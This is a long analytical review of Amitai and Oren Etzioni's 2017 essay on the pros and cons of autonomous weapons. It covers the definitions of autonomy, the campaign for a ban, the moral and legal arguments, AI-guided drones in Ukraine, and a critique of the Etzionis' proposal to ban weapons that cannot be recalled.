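# "Pros and Cons of Autonomous Weapons Systems" by Amitai and Oren Etzioni (2017)

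## The essay, its authors and the debate in 2017

"Pros and Cons of Autonomous Weapons Systems" is an essay on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, published it in the May–June 2017 issue of Military Review, the US Army's professional journal (pp. 72–80). They conclude that a ban on all autonomous weapons is impractical, because armed forces already rely on many weapons with some autonomy and will not give them up. They recommend finding out whether states would agree to ban a much smaller class, weapons that nobody can recall after launch and whose missions nobody can abort.

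The Etzionis spend most of the essay reviewing other people's arguments, and they offer no new data. They start with the military and moral case for autonomous weapons, then cover the case against them and the difficulty of defining autonomy. They present their own proposal only in the last page or so.

Army readers had reasons to care about the essay's subject. In introducing the issue, *Military Review*'s editor in chief, Lt. Col. Erica Cameron, listed autonomous weapons among the features of modern operations that doctrine seldom covers in full. In March 2017 the Army's Training and Doctrine Command had published a strategy for robotic and autonomous systems, with aims such as lightening soldiers' workloads, and the journal printed a notice of it beside the essay. Pentagon leaders had not settled the policy question either. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, the arms control researcher Frank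 Sauer (2016) quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, as ruling out letting a machine make lethal decisions, except where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. Work added that a competitor might be more willing to hand over that authority, and that the Pentagon had not fully worked out how it would respond. Serving officers had also written a good deal of the literature that the Etzionis review, in outlets such as *Joint Force Quarterly* and the *Air Force Law Review*. *Military Review* prints its articles as the views of their authors, so the essay is not a statement of Army policy.

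### The authors and the two versions of the text

Amitai Etzioni was a professor of international relations at George Washington University and had been a senior adviser in the Carter White House. He was best known as a communitarian, a thinker who stresses a community's shared norms alongside individual rights. This outlook appears once in the essay. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had suggested that the United States develop norms for autonomous weapons rather than binding rules, and the Etzionis describe this as something like "a communitarian solution". Oren Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle and a professor at the University of Washington.

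Father and son had already written together in 2016 about how to keep AI systems under control. In *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, they proposed "AI guardians", a second layer of AI systems that would oversee the first. According to UW CSE's *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values*, a notice from Oren Etzioni's university department, they gave three reasons: AI systems learn and so may stray from their initial instructions, they are becoming harder for people to understand, and they increasingly act without human input. A guardian need not be smarter than the system it oversees, just as a circuit breaker is much simpler than the wiring it protects. They wrote that humans "should have the ultimate say". The weapons essay applies a similar idea to war, since no human has the final say over a weapon that nobody can recall.

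In the essay's notes, the Etzionis cite their other joint paper, *Keeping AI Legal*, and mention a driverless car that broke the traffic rules by going too slowly on a highway, which left it unclear who should get the ticket. They use the case to illustrate a worry about who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

Amitai Etzioni reused the essay as chapter 16 of his open-access book *Happiness is the Wrong Metric* (2018), crediting his son as co-author and noting that the chapter "draws on" the article. The two texts are close and contain the same proposal. In the article, the Etzionis credit their three-way classification of weapons to the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, while in the chapter they introduce it as a scheme that "seems useful" and cite the organisation only for the third category. The scope of a feasible ban also differs slightly, from "deployment and mass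 production" in the article to deployment and "perhaps" mass production in the chapter.

### What the terms mean

In this debate, an autonomous weapon usually means one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense adopted nearly the same wording in its Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, also looks at whether a weapon can "independently select and attack targets".

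The Etzionis instead call a machine autonomous if it makes decisions based on information it has gathered itself and acts on "its own deliberations", beyond the instructions its makers and users gave it. They also show how little agreement there was inside the Pentagon about what autonomy meant. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, treated it as a kind of high-end automation, so an ordinary aircraft autopilot could qualify. A 2011 Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems described systems that decide for themselves which information matters, and whose individual actions are therefore not fully predictable. A treaty based on the board's definition would cover equipment that has flown for decades, while one based on the roadmap's might cover very little that existed in 2017.

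Human Rights Watch sorted weapons into three categories by the human's role. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. The Etzionis' example is Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system, which detects a rocket and predicts its path, but a soldier decides whether to fire the interceptor. A weapon with a human on the loop can select and attack targets by itself while a person supervises and can override it. For example, the Phalanx gun, which US Navy ships have carried since the 1980s, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without any command. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without any human input or interaction.

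Real systems do not always fit a single category. The SGR-A1, a sentry robot that Samsung built for the border between the two Koreas, detects intruders and warns them. A soldier can then fire its machine gun remotely, or the robot can fire by itself in fully automatic mode, so its category depends on the mode. Iron Dome is also hard to classify, since Sauer lists it with Phalanx among systems that can engage a target without a human pressing the button. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that by 2015 at least 30 countries had fielded or were developing weapons with a human on the loop.

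International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. The two rules that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Applying either rule takes more than recognising objects. Human Rights Watch points out in *Making the Case* (2016) that a soldier may have to judge from a tone of voice or a gesture whether a person intends to fight or to surrender. To judge proportionality, attackers must weigh two unlike things in circumstances that change during the attack.

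Many supporters of a ban want each use of force to be under "meaningful human control," a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Sauer contrasts it with the Pentagon directive's call for "appropriate levels of human judgment," since someone might decide that in certain circumstances the appropriate level is none. But the meaning of the newer phrase was unclear too. Heather Roff, a political scientist who was trying to define it, described the common reaction in Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, from 2015: "we all like the way it sounds, but what does it mean?" In April 2016, Red Cross delegates told government experts in Geneva that nearly everyone agreed on the need for human control, but that it was unclear whether control during a weapon's design and deployment could make up for little or none at the moment of attack.

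### The debate from 2012 to 2017

The public debate over autonomous weapons had been running for about four and a half years when the essay came out. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, by Bonnie Docherty, on 19 November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued its directive. Docherty argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with humanitarian law and would remove non-legal protections, such as a soldier's reluctance to fire on people he pities. The military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, call the organisation's position "forceful and unambiguous". Michael Schmitt was one of the position's main critics, and the Etzionis discuss his reply to Human Rights Watch.

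Stephen Goose (2015), in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, credits the report with helping to start the first widespread public debate on the subject. Goose directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, so he was not a neutral judge of the report's influence, but the change he describes among governments is clear. The number that had made a public statement on fully autonomous weapons rose from almost none in late 2012 to more than fifty by early 2015.

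In April 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. They modelled it on the campaigns that had won treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. By October 2016 it had more than 61 member groups in 26 countries.

In a report to the UN Human Rights Council from the same month, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, recommended that states declare moratoria on testing, producing, transferring and deploying what he called lethal autonomous robotics until they had agreed on an international framework. This proposal was milder because it left open what the framework would allow.

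Scientists entered the debate collectively in October 2013, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small network of roboticists, ethicists and others, issued a call for a ban that drew more than 270 signatures from 37 countries. The signatories argued that nobody had shown that robots would be able to identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge the proportionate use of force. They also held, as a matter of principle, that people must not delegate decisions about violent force to machines.

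A much larger group followed with an open letter on 28 July 2015. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced it at a conference on artificial intelligence in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technology, had helped to organise it. Max Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the time of the announcement. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 2,981 researchers and 17,190 other endorsers.

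Unlike Docherty, the letter's signatories worry chiefly about an arms race. They warn that autonomous weapons would become cheap and easy to obtain, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and that the public reaction could harm AI research in general. They ask for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Etzionis remark that offensive weapons are often hard to tell from defensive ones.

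Oren Etzioni signed the letter. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, a repost of it, lists him as chief executive of the Allen Institute. The essay's paragraph on the letter names Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Stephen Hawking and Noam Chomsky among the signatories, but not Oren Etzioni. His signature makes it even harder to read the essay as the work of people opposed to any ban. It does not show that he wanted everything the Campaign wanted, since the letter does not define meaningful human control and covers only offensive weapons.

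Governments were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. They had used the treaty in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons preemptively. But supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions had given up on the CCW and negotiated treaties elsewhere.

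The CCW states agreed in November 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, and held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. Sauer reports that 14 countries had called for a preventive ban by October 2016. No country had vigorously defended developing the weapons, though Israel and the United States had argued that they might bring benefits. In December 2016 the states agreed to set up a formal group of governmental experts, with talks to begin in 2017. The group had not yet met when the essay appeared.

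### What the Campaign asked for

Going into 2017, the Campaign demanded a new, legally binding treaty that would pre-emptively ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch describes these as weapons that would "select and engage targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks". The phrase "over individual attacks" is important because, on this view, a commander who sends out a weapon and leaves it to find its own targets does not control the attacks that follow.

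The demand was broad, but Goose told the AI researchers that the Campaign did not oppose military robotics, or even advances in the autonomy of weapons. It wanted to stop research only on technology that had no use outside fully autonomous weapons, or that the researchers explicitly intended for them. Its concern was with future weapons, though it also wanted governments to examine how far existing systems kept humans in control. Sauer thought a treaty might well exempt defences that fire only at incoming munitions, so a ban on these terms would not necessarily have removed Phalanx from the Navy's ships.

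The Etzionis never mention the Campaign by name in either version of their text, though they cite Human Rights Watch, the scientists' call and the open letter. They also propose to ban "fully autonomous weapons", the Campaign's central term, but they use it to mean weapons whose missions nobody can abort and which nobody can recall once launched. A drone that hunted over a city for an hour and chose each target itself would be fully autonomous in the Campaign's sense, but the Etzionis' ban would not cover it if its operators could still order it home.

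## The arguments for and against, and how well they hold

### Military advantages

"Pros and Cons of Autonomous Weapons Systems" begins with the military case for the weapons. Supporters call them a "force multiplier" because a mission needs fewer soldiers and each soldier achieves more. They also say the weapons carry combat into places that armies could not reach before and save soldiers' lives by taking over dangerous missions. In a roadmap for unmanned systems covering 2007 to 2032, the Pentagon adds that robots are better suited than people to dull, dangerous or dirty work, such as long flights, bomb disposal and missions in nuclear clouds.

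Most of these benefits come from taking the person out of the vehicle, so a remote-controlled machine offers them too. By 2007 US forces had used TALON, a small ground robot, on more than 50,000 bomb-disposal missions in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to StrategyPage's *Combat Droids Mature* (2007). In the US Army's *Robots to extend reach of battlefield control, says Army robotics expert*, the official Don Sando credits ground robots with saving lives in this work. He also predicts that a brigade with large numbers of unmanned combat vehicles will control ten times as much ground, but this does not depend on the vehicles choosing their own targets.

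Major Jason DeSon makes a similar argument about air combat in the *Air Force Law Review*. Tight turns at high speed put a heavy physical strain on fighter pilots, and the concentration required exhausts them. A pilot controlling the plane from the ground would also avoid the physical strain, though he could still get tired. DeSon adds that a fully autonomous plane could make truly random moves to confuse an opponent. Those moves would require software to fly the plane, but a person could still choose its targets.

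Schmitt and Thurnher identify advantages that do depend on autonomy. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a large crew, at least 55 people for a Predator drone by some estimates, and more autonomy generally means fewer operators. An enemy can also jam or hack the link to the operator. A remote operator may also react too slowly once the other side has automated its weapons. Thurnher had already made the points about speed and jamming in a 2012 article that the Etzionis quote. He wrote there that lethal autonomous robots could strike "even when communications links have been severed".

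Captain Michael Byrnes of the US Air Force makes the boldest prediction about speed. He thinks a single unmanned aircraft with machine-controlled manoeuvring and aim could destroy an entire fleet of piloted planes, given enough fuel and a few hundred rounds of ammunition. The war in Ukraine has not tested this, because the AI drones that have made a difference there are mostly cheap, expendable craft that hit vehicles and supply convoys.

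### Jamming and onboard targeting in Ukraine

Thurnher's point about severed links has held up best. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera. He came away disillusioned, partly because jamming cut the drones off so easily. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that after Jajcay left, Ukrainian forces began using AI guidance on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025. In 2026 they extended it to fixed-wing drones, which strike supply convoys as far as about 150 miles behind the front.

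NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. The pilot flies it by hand and picks a target on his monitor. When a red flash signals that the drone has locked on, he lets go of the stick, and an onboard computer can steer the last 500 metres. For *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) interviewed a pilot with the call sign Mex who had attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. He said he could not have hit it without the guidance system.

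But in these strikes a person still chooses the target. Schmitt and Thurnher would call such a drone semi-autonomous, like a missile that steers itself to a target after a pilot has locked it on. The Ukrainian government says that a human must make every decision to strike. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, suggests that full autonomy may be technically possible but that armed forces hardly want it. The promised reduction in crew has not happened either, because a pilot still has to fly each drone most of the way.

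Armies can also counter jamming without AI. Both sides fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands where radio cannot. However, the spool takes up room and, according to people interviewed for GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, its windings dampen the warhead's fragments. So jamming has driven the use of onboard guidance, as Thurnher expected, but it has not forced armies to let weapons choose their own targets.

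But it is becoming harder to tell who or what makes that choice. Mex said that he could mark a point two or three kilometres short of a car and the system would adjust to the car by itself. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that software on long-range drones identifies military equipment in live video during the final approach. If a pilot points a drone at a column of trucks and the software picks one, both have helped select the target.

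On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that AI had selected the target. Operators had only directed the drone towards an area, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The peace campaigner Steve Staples adds, in *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026), that the investigators found a consumer-grade Nvidia minicomputer but no antenna, and that the developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were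 the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The finding comes from one side in the war, but it is based on physical evidence.

In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban on autonomous weapons premature because no such weapons had "even left the drawing board". Horowitz wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016) that they did not generally exist. The objection that a ban is premature is much weaker after Zaporizhzhia.

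### The cost figures

The essay's financial argument has been widely repeated. The Etzionis report that each US soldier in Afghanistan cost the Pentagon about $850,000 a year, while TALON, which they describe as a small armed robot, cost $230,000 to build and was relatively cheap to maintain. They took both numbers from The Fiscal Times' *How a New Army of Robots Can Cut the Defense Budget* (2013).

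The comparison sets a yearly cost against a purchase price. It also assumes that the robot replaces the soldier. A soldier drives TALON by remote control, so an army that sends one to Afghanistan pays for both, which on these figures comes to about $1.08 million in the first year, before maintenance. The robot saves money only if the unit can then manage with fewer people, or if it prevents deaths and injuries that would have cost more. The Fiscal Times itself predicted that commanders would use robots as companions to soldiers rather than replacements, and that the real savings would come from medical care. It did not present TALON as autonomous, and it listed the Pentagon's programme for robots that "can act autonomously" as a separate item, with $11 million invested. The article is also not a careful source, since it gives the Navy's spending on one experimental drone, the X-47B, as $813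 billion, presumably a mistake for $813 million.

The $850,000 figure is better sourced, but it does not measure how much money one soldier fewer would save. CNN's *Cost of Troops in Afghanistan is Rising* (2012) traces it to the Pentagon's comptroller, Robert Hale, who gave it in answer to a senator's question at a budget hearing. Salary made up a tiny fraction of it. Other estimates divided the war budget differently. Baron (2013), in *Each U.S. Troop In Afghanistan Now Costs $2.1 Million*, reports an average of about $1.3 million for the preceding years and $2.1 million for 2014, although the cost of employing a soldier had not risen by 60 per cent within a year. Pentagon officials attributed the increase to the expense of bringing troops and equipment home, but an outside budget analyst disputed that explanation.

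An older version of the argument at least compared equivalent costs. Government Executive's *No Robots in TRICARE* (2005) quotes a *New York Times* report that a soldier cost about $4 million over a lifetime and that a robot soldier might cost a tenth of that or less. The robot figure was a guess about a machine nobody had built.

General Robert Cone's numbers need similar care. The Etzionis write that Cone, who ran the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, suggested in 2014 that "support robots" could let a brigade shrink from 4,000 to 3,000 soldiers and remain just as effective. Their source, Ackerman, reports in *U.S. Army Considers Replacing Thousands of Soldiers With Robots* that the Army was studying the possibility. The Army was already shrinking for other reasons, and Cone was asking which jobs it could automate. "Support robots" is Ackerman's phrase, and he applies it mainly to vehicles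 and aircraft that carry supplies. Some would be autonomous, but they would not be weapons. Cone hoped to keep more of the fighting soldiers and cut the staff behind them.

### The moral case for autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that future robots could behave more humanely in battle than people do. A robot needs no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot first. Fear and hysteria do not affect its judgement, and it can process more sensor data than a person can, without distorting it to fit preconceptions. In mixed teams, robots could also report abuses that human comrades would cover up.

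The last of these claims has some support. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. But a camera on an ordinary vehicle could record the abuse just as well. Removing the fear of death does not require autonomy either, because an operator in a distant control room is already safe. Judgement free of emotion is the only part of Arkin's argument that specifically concerns autonomous weapons. It is a forecast, and it depends on software that can tell who is a threat, because a robot's ability to wait calmly is no benefit if it then shoots the wrong person.

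The Etzionis then cite a 2013 *Military Review* article by Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Pryer for a related ethical advantage. Pryer draws on neuroscience research suggesting that extreme stress can shut down the brain circuits responsible for self-control, which leads some soldiers to commit sexual assaults and other crimes they would otherwise be less likely to commit. Taking people out of high-stress combat might therefore prevent such crimes, but remote control would do this too. Pryer is also an odd source to cite in favour of these weapons, because he leaves aside whether robot warfare is ethical in the abstract and warns that it outrages the populations whose support the United States most needs, which helps to keep its wars going. The Etzionis report this warning fairly, but they put it under "Moral Justifications" and never weigh it against the military advantages, as they should have.

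Emotion can also restrain soldiers. The Etzionis report Human Rights Watch's fear that a dictator could send robots against his own people without worrying that the robots might sympathise with their victims and turn on him.

### The moral case against them

Besides the 2015 open letter and the UN rapporteur's call for moratoria, the essay cites the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who wants to ban "autonomous lethal targeting" because he thinks it violates the principle of distinction. Even people find it hard to tell civilians from combatants, and Sharkey expects machines to do worse.

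Schmitt and Thurnher answer that modern sensors can measure an object's size and speed, determine what it is made of, intercept its communications and watch it for a long time before an attack. They add that the law cannot hold a machine to a higher standard than a person, and that fighters disguised as civilians have been fooling people for centuries. These arguments are good for tanks and warships, but less so for a man in ordinary clothes. The Lupynis drone's neural network recognises kinds of object, such as tanks and light armoured vehicles. In the test that NPR watched, the drone's target was a dilapidated car with a company employee at the wheel. Recognising a car does not show whether its driver is a soldier, and the pilot still had to judge that.

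The Zaporizhzhia strike does not settle the matter either. According to Staples, the software aimed at propane tanks and missed; it did not mistake civilians for soldiers. Whoever sent the drone to a petrol station had already put civilians at risk. The deaths fit the scientists' general warning about collateral damage better than Sharkey's specific warning about distinguishing civilians from soldiers.

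The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that under the law of war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for civilian deaths, so nobody may use a weapon that makes it impossible to identify who that is. The Etzionis explain that when a soldier fires a rifle, responsibility runs from him to the commander who gave the order. But if an autonomous weapon makes a bad decision, the cause may be a fault in the program or the machine's own deliberations, so it is unclear whom to blame.

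One reply, from the Washington Post's *Robots could eventually replace soldiers in warfare. Is that a good thing?* (2016), is that everyone up the chain of command is responsible if commanders deploy a system they should not have deployed. *Warfare* points to the person who switched the weapon on, but concedes that blaming this person seems unfair if the machine did something unpredictable. That unfairness is central to Sparrow's argument. The more an army can foresee what its weapon will do, the easier it is to hold the commander responsible, but the less the army gains from the weapon's autonomy. The responsibility gap looks small at Zaporizhzhia, because the software attacked the kind of object its developers had chosen, in the area where its operators had sent it.

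The Etzionis also mention a more gradual danger. In 2002, the military strategist Thomas K. Adams warned that people might end up making only the initial policy decisions about a war, with merely symbolic authority over the automated systems that fought it.

### Upstream and downstream regulation

The Etzionis sort the proposed remedies by when they would apply. "Upstream regulation" means anticipating where a technology is going and drawing red lines before it gets there. They count Sharkey, Sparrow and the signatories of the open letter among its supporters. "Downstream regulation" means writing rules to fit each advance after it happens.

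Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman favour the downstream approach because they expect morality to change along with the technology. They suggest that people who are used to machines driving cars and performing surgery will probably become more comfortable with AI in weapons too. They want the United States to set norms for research as well as deployment. The government would have to resist its instinct for secrecy and refuse to leave the moral high ground to campaigners who demand a "grand international treaty".

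The argument is incomplete, because people may come to accept a practice without being right to, and habits formed with cars, whose makers try to avoid killing anyone, may be a poor guide to weapons. Recent events also weaken the case for waiting. In November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder wrote that there were still almost no binding international standards on AI-assisted weapons, although Ukraine had already installed some of these systems in thousands of drones. Ukraine's rule that a human decides each strike is the kind of norm Anderson and Waxman had in mind. But a country fighting for survival can drop such a rule when it becomes inconvenient, and President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

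### The replies to the critics

George Lucas Jr., a military ethicist, thinks that both sides have confused machine autonomy with moral autonomy. A Roomba vacuum cleaner and a Patriot missile both carry out their tasks with little supervision, but neither can refuse on moral grounds. Because robots feel no anger and seek no revenge, Lucas thinks engineers should focus on safety and reliability instead of ethics. The Etzionis reply in one sentence that safety is itself a moral value. They could have added that if moral language does not apply to robots, Arkin's humane robot is only a reliable one. Sparrow's problem also remains, because a machine that cannot be a moral agent cannot be blamed.

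Two Army lawyers, Shane Reeves and William Johnson, point out that some battlefields, such as those underwater and in space, contain no civilians. Autonomous weapons could spare combatants there without endangering civilians. The Etzionis accept this but note that it is not a reason to oppose banning the weapons everywhere else, which includes most battlefields.

Michael Schmitt's reply is the most substantial. He distinguishes a weapon that is unlawful in itself from the unlawful use of a lawful one. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that someone can use unlawfully, for example by shooting a civilian. He and Thurnher give the example of Iraq's Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1990–91, which were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities but could lawfully be used against troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a robot that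 cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could still lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert.

This refutes critics who say that existing law already forbids every autonomous weapon, but it has little bearing on whether states should make new law. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines because of their effects in practice, even though an army can lay one where no civilian will ever walk. The Etzionis respond only that some limits on autonomous weapons would still be needed. They do not make the landmine comparison here, though they cite the mine treaty a page later.

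Finally, Gregory and Diana Noone argue that this part of the debate is a red herring because everyone already agrees that any autonomous weapon must comply with the law of armed conflict. Unfortunately, the Etzionis don't comment on this argument. Sharkey and Schmitt agree on the rule but disagree about whether machines can follow it, and the Noones' observation doesn't settle that.

### What the essay leaves thin

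The Etzionis give human dignity very little attention. They quote the principle at the end of the scientists' 2013 call, but move straight on to whether machines can identify targets. The dignity objection would apply even if machines could do so perfectly. The Washington Post piece argues that taking a life is a moral decision, and that a machine can only mimic such decisions without considering what they mean. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* replies that people kill out of fatigue, anger and prejudice, and that the objection makes no sense because people will still program and launch the weapons. That reply is persuasive for a drone whose pilot has picked out a particular tank, but much less so if the operator has decided only where to send the weapon, since nobody has then considered the people it kills.

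The essay also barely discusses the risk that an enemy might hack an autonomous weapon and turn it on friendly forces or civilians, which Schmitt and Thurnher call the "one real risk" of weapons going astray.

Accidental escalation is a more serious omission. The Etzionis remark that a missile shield can destabilise relations between nuclear powers, and they worry about malfunctions, but they do not consider what happens when two sides' autonomous weapons meet in a crisis. Each side's weapons might classify the other's movements as an attack and respond before any commander understood what was happening. The speed that Thurnher and Byrnes count as an advantage would make this more likely. Ukraine offers little evidence about this risk, because Russia and Ukraine were already in a full-scale war when they began to put AI in their drones.

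## The proposed ban on weapons that cannot be recalled

### How the Etzionis reach their proposal

The Etzionis assume that no nation will give up autonomous weapons unless its adversaries do the same. Pentagon officials had similar worries. Frank Kendall, the department's head of acquisition, warned in August 2016 that others would not be "as constrained as we are", a remark that the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2018) quotes in a briefing.

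The Etzionis cite past treaties as evidence that a mutual agreement is possible. They consider the bans on anti-personnel mines, chemical weapons and biological weapons "quite well honored and enforced". They describe the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as more complicated, but credit it with stopping several nations from developing nuclear arms.

They argue that the ban would have to focus on deployment and perhaps mass production. Some campaigners also want to outlaw research and testing, but engineers can develop autonomous weapons in small workshops, where satellites will not find them. The ban also could not cover every degree of autonomy, because states would then have to scrap many weapons they have already deployed. Chemical weapons are easier to define than autonomous weapons, apart from marginal cases such as the irritants that police use.

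The Etzionis propose banning weapons that nobody can recall after launch and whose missions nobody can abort. If one malfunctioned and attacked a city, there would be no way to stop it. They compare such weapons to unmarked landmines, which go on killing after the two sides have made peace. The Etzionis hope that if states agreed to this ban and found a way to verify it, they might later limit weapons that are highly but not fully autonomous.

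The mine treaty does not fit well with their first premise, because many states joined it although Russia, China and the United States did not. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because of the threat from Russia, which supports the premise but makes the treaty a weaker precedent. T. X. Hammes, who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, argues in his Atlantic Council article that such restrictions have repeatedly failed, from a medieval pope's ban on crossbows to the naval treaty of the 1920s.

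Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, count the bans on mines, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes, but note that Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons in Syria with minimal consequences. They think arms control is more likely to work if there is a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, if a weapon's horror outweighs its military value, if states can check on each other, and if few states need to agree. The Etzionis' proposal is mainly an attempt to draw a clear line. It does worse on the number of states that would need to agree, because drones are cheap and many countries can build them.

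### Four definitions of autonomy

The Etzionis quote three definitions of autonomy before giving their own, and none of the four mentions whether a weapon can be recalled. Phalanx, the US Navy gun that shoots down missiles, is a good test of how much these definitions differ.

Phalanx and an autopilot both easily meet the Defense Science Board's broad definition. Phalanx also meets the Red Cross definition because it attacks targets independently, which an autopilot does not do. But Phalanx would probably not meet the Pentagon roadmap's definition, because a gun that reacts to fast objects flying towards a ship hardly has to work out which information matters.

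The Etzionis define autonomy most strictly, because their autonomous machine goes beyond its instructions. Even the systems in the roadmap have to stay within the laws and strategies that humans provide.

The Red Cross definition is close to the most common one, which *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces to the Pentagon's 2012 directive. Both definitions describe something a weapon does, so a lawyer can check whether a particular weapon does it. The Etzionis' definition requires judging whether software has deliberated, and perhaps no weapon in service in 2017 would have met it.

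The Etzionis' proposed ban does not depend on this definition, because how much a machine deliberates has little to do with whether anyone can recall it. Nobody can order a landmine to stop, though it doesn't deliberate, while a sophisticated drone might plan its entire mission and still return when ordered.

### Applying the recall test to six weapons

The table applies the Etzionis' test, taken literally, and the usual test of whether a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

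| Weapon | Who or what selects the target? | Can anyone stop it after launch or activation? | Would the recall ban cover it? | Does it select and attack by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome | The system identifies a rocket; a soldier decides whether to fire | Yes, by withholding the order to fire | No | No, on the Etzionis' account |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | A soldier, or the robot if it has a working automatic mode | Yes, though perhaps not before the first burst | No | Only in automatic mode |
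| Phalanx | The system, once the crew has activated it | Yes, with an override switch | No | Yes |
| Homing missile | A person | Usually not | Yes | No |
| Drone that keeps choosing and attacking targets after losing its radio link | The drone | No, unless contact returns | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mine | Nobody; the victim sets it off | Not remotely, though someone can dig it up | Yes, if laying it counts as launching | Yes, in effect |

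Accounts of the first two weapons differ. Sauer puts Iron Dome in the same group as Phalanx, while *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control, describes Iron Dome as automated rather than autonomous. The Etzionis rely on a 2008 report for the US Navy for their account of the SGR-A1's automatic mode, but a spokesman for the manufacturer later denied that the robot could fire by itself. If he was right, the Etzionis should have listed it as a weapon with a human in the loop. The proposed ban would not cover it in either case, because a soldier can switch it off.

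The word "launch" is hard to apply to any of the three defensive systems. Nobody can recall a bullet or, usually, an interceptor rocket, so the test only makes sense if it applies to the whole system.

The two tests give opposite answers for Phalanx and the homing missile. Scharre described the missile problem in *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (World Economic Forum, September 2017). Armed forces have used "fire-and-forget" torpedoes and missiles since the Second World War, and nobody can recall them after launch. But a human has decided to destroy the target, and the missile only carries out the decision. Taken literally, the Etzionis' ban would therefore outlaw many of the ordinary weapons they wanted to leave alone. It would also cover Ukrainian drones that steer themselves over the last few hundred metres to a target the pilot has chosen, whenever jamming prevents the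 pilot from calling off the attack.

The obvious fix is to ban only weapons that both select their own targets and cannot be stopped. The Etzionis probably meant this, since they discuss recall right after describing weapons with the human out of the loop. Of the six weapons in the table, the ban would then cover only the drone and the mine, and the mine already has its own treaty. It might also cover Harpy, an Israeli drone that more than ten nations operate. Hammes explains that Harpy's crew programs it before launch to fly to an area and use electromagnetic sensors to hunt for a class of targets. The ban would apply to it only if the crew could not call it off.

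Combining the tests does not solve the opposite problem, that a weapon with an abort switch may kill before anyone can press it. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to notice a problem and react. Phalanx has an automatic mode because incoming missiles leave so little time to respond, and a supervisor would have just as little time to notice that the gun had targeted a friendly aircraft. An operator watching many drones at once might not notice a mistake at all. The Etzionis' ban would allow these weapons as long as somebody could, in principle, press the switch.

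### When the enemy cuts the link

The Etzionis themselves, quoting Thurnher, count the ability to keep fighting without a radio link among the advantages of autonomous weapons. They do not mention that nobody can recall a weapon while it is fighting without a link.

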